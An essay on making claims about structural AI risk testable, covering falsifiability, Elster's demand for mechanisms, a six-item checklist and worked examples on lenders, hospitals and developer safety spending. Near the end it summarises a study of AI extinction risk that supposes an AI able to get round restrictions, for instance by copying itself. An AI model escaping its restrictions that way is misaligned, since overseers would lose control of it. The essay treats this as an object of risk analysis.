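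A defender can also reply that if the lack of a distinguishing test discredits the pessimist, it discredits the optimist too. Someone who expects competition to intensify but institutions to cope will predict much the same events for years as someone who expects institutions to collapse. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence that the two sides share many of their facts. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, opposing guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. More facts about the present may therefore settle little unless the two sides expect different ones.

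Philosophers of science have doubts about falsifiability. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* argues that falsifiability is far too simple a way to sort good claims from bad, because evidence supports claims in complicated ways. An essay in Scientific American says that scientists rely on the preponderance of evidence, not on one or a few contrary results. An analyst therefore needs to say which results would make the claim less likely, but doesn't need a single decisive experiment.

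Some claims fail even this standard, such as "AI is changing society in ways that nobody can detect", which no result could count against. Other claims have consequences that people could observe but should not try to bring about. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, point out that nobody should run an experiment to test whether AI would cause human extinction, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI.

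Most structural claims could be tested but haven't been. For example, a supervisor with access to old loan applications could count the people whom all ten lenders refuse. Structural claims are easier to test than claims about extinction because the early stages of structural harm happen in ordinary companies, where mistakes are survivable and researchers can compare regions. But they are also harder to test in one respect, because a slow decline nearly always has several plausible causes.

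### Explanations that need a mechanism

A functional explanation accounts for something by its effects, such as the claim that the state exists because it serves the ruling class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the social theorist Jon Elster objected in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor".

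One example is the claim that capitalists keep some people unemployed to hold down wages. For this to happen, each employer would have to stop hiring while another worker would still be profitable. Most of the benefit from lower wages would go to rival firms, so no single employer has a reason to do it.

The same mistake is easy to make about AI. The region's hotels may well benefit when the lenders refuse seasonal workers, because desperate people will work for little. But the lenders gain nothing from that, so the hotels' benefit doesn't explain the refusals. Talk of what "the system" wants, or of what Moloch demands, can hide the same failure to show how a benefit to one group causes another to act.

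The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a functional explanation can be sound if someone shows how the benefit brings about the thing it explains. The hotels might own shares in the lenders and press them to refuse seasonal workers. Selection is another possible mechanism. If lenders that keep reviewers go bankrupt, reviewers disappear because dismissing them is profitable, even if no manager ever makes that calculation. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's own demand for mechanisms is a better basis for defending functional explanation than Cohen's theory.

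Elster's demand came from methodological individualism, the view that society must be explained by what individuals do and why. Ylikoski (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, quotes Elster's definition, under which all social phenomena can in principle be explained by individuals' properties, goals, beliefs and actions.

There are good reasons not to demand this every time. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States in the 1990s, including in New York and San Francisco, which had very different approaches to policing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if criminologists traced the fall to a drop in the number of young men, that would be a real discovery, even if they never learned what any offender was thinking.

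An account of individuals can also leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* discusses an example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit in which crime rises after unemployment does. A list of the people who lost their jobs and turned to crime identifies who committed the offences, but the rise in unemployment explains why other people would probably have committed similar ones if these people hadn't. An analyst who replaces the actors in a process is likewise checking whether different actors would have produced a similar result.

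*Methodological individualism today* (2012) takes the middle position that anyone who makes a claim about a large social structure should be confident that an individual-level account exists. In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright reject the aim of reducing everything to individuals but still think it important to work out such accounts. An analyst of structural risk should normally provide one, because a claim about incentives is a claim about what somebody gains. The account can stop at firms if their budgets and board decisions explain the outcome.

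### Six things to write down

1. **Named structure:** the incentive, rule or dependence behind the harm.
2. **Mechanism:** what each kind of actor does because of it, and why.
3. **Counterfactual:** how far the risk would fall without the structure, and how far if only one actor changed.
4. **Observable sign:** something that people can measure before the worst happens.
5. **Time span:** when the sign should appear.
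6. **Refuting evidence:** a result that would lead the analyst to withdraw the claim.

The mechanism deserves the most suspicion. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers in the podcast interviews stated about 91% of their factual premises but left about a third of their causal premises unstated.

Swoboda and colleagues show how to examine a causal claim link by link. Critics often say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and so distracts people from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk caused this, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had increased both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms. The critics' claim may still be true, but it needs separate evidence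 that the talk increased investment and that this investment distracts people from present harms.

The table applies the six items to two common claims about AI.

| | "Competition lowers developers' spending on safety" | "AI is eroding institutional resilience" |
|---|---|---|
| Named structure | Partly: competition for what? | No, because AI is a technology, not a structure |
| Mechanism | Yes: safety work uses staff and computers that could speed up the next release | No: "eroding" only describes the result |
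| Counterfactual | Implied: less competition, more spending | None |
| Observable sign | Yes, if developers open their accounts | Possible, such as recovery time after a shock |
| Time span | None | None, apart from "is" |
| Refuting evidence | Unclear until "spending" has a definition | None |

### Competition and spending on safety

The claim about competition passes Elster's test, because each developer has its own reason to cut safety spending. Its weak point is the word "spending", which could mean an amount or a share of the budget. If a company's total budget grows from 100 to 400 units and its safety budget from 10 to 20, its safety spending has doubled in amount but halved as a share. Both a defender and a critic of the claim could cite this result as support.

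The claim is also hard to disprove, because if spending on safety rises, a defender can say that it would have risen more without competition. A comparison group makes this defence harder. A testable version might be: "When a rival comes within three months of a developer's best model, the developer cuts the share of its computing that it uses for safety work within the next six months, compared with developers whose lead has not changed." If the share stayed level or rose about as often as it fell, the analyst would have to give up this version.

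Even then, the evidence would be limited because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a new chief executive or an embarrassing incident at one of them could change the result. Competition might also raise spending if customers prefer a careful supplier, and the test should be able to detect that too.

### AI and institutional resilience

The claim about resilience is much weaker, though not hopeless. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* does give a mechanism in its misinformation example, where misinformation leads to distrust, which leads to a poorer response to a crisis. The essay suggests COVID-19 as a precedent, because a lack of sources that both American parties believed may have made people more reluctant to accept vaccines and masks. That precedent supports only the link from distrust to a poor response, not the link from AI to distrust.

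An analyst could rewrite the claim by choosing one kind of institution and one shock: "Where funders reward hospitals for cutting staff costs, hospitals replace their schedulers with AI. Within three years, they take longer to restore normal service after a computer failure than hospitals that kept their schedulers." Each hospital that kept its schedulers would lose money under this funding rule, so the problem could be structural.

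Annual drills would provide the data. Suppose both groups of hospitals needed 10 hours to recover at the start. Three years later, the hospitals with AI need 16 hours and the others need 14. The others slowed by four hours without AI, perhaps because all the hospitals' computer systems have become more complicated, so the analyst should attribute only two of the AI hospitals' six extra hours to replacing the schedulers. If both groups needed 16 hours, the analyst should withdraw the claim for these hospitals. To test whether the funding rule matters, the analyst would also need a region where funders pay for backup staff.

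A good result for hospitals would provide little evidence about courts or parliaments. Someone defending the original sentence needs several such findings and must then show that the weaknesses affect one another.

### Real risks that fail the checklist

Some real risks give no early sign. In the lending case, the shared model has a 5% chance of serious failure each year, so the chance of ten years without one is about 60%. An analyst who promised to withdraw the warning after ten quiet years would therefore probably end up withdrawing a true claim. To bring the chance of that mistake below 5%, the analyst would have to wait 59 years.

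Kovarik and colleagues examine a harder case, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis sets no threshold for what counts as extreme, so a harmless system today can't refute it. A theoretical model might help, but only if it included enough of the world to be informative. For example, the AI system in the model must be able to take apart almost anything around it. It must also have at least one way round restrictions, such as copying itself or doing something its designers did not foresee. Experts would also need to work out the system's best strategy rigorously. They can do this for simple games, but those leave out most of what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current science might be unable to detect the causes of such a risk, whether or not the risk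 is real.

A sound statistical finding can also fail the checklist because nobody has worked out the mechanism, as the explanation of falling crime would have. So a claim that fails an item may still justify a cheap, easily reversed precaution, such as keeping two reviewers at each lender.

This exception needs limits, because otherwise anyone could defend any prediction by saying that the danger gives no warning. The person making the claim should explain why there would be no warning, and test whatever parts can be tested. The supervisor of the ten lenders, for instance, could have staff give the model a thousand unusual applications in an afternoon and see whether it fails, instead of waiting 59 years.
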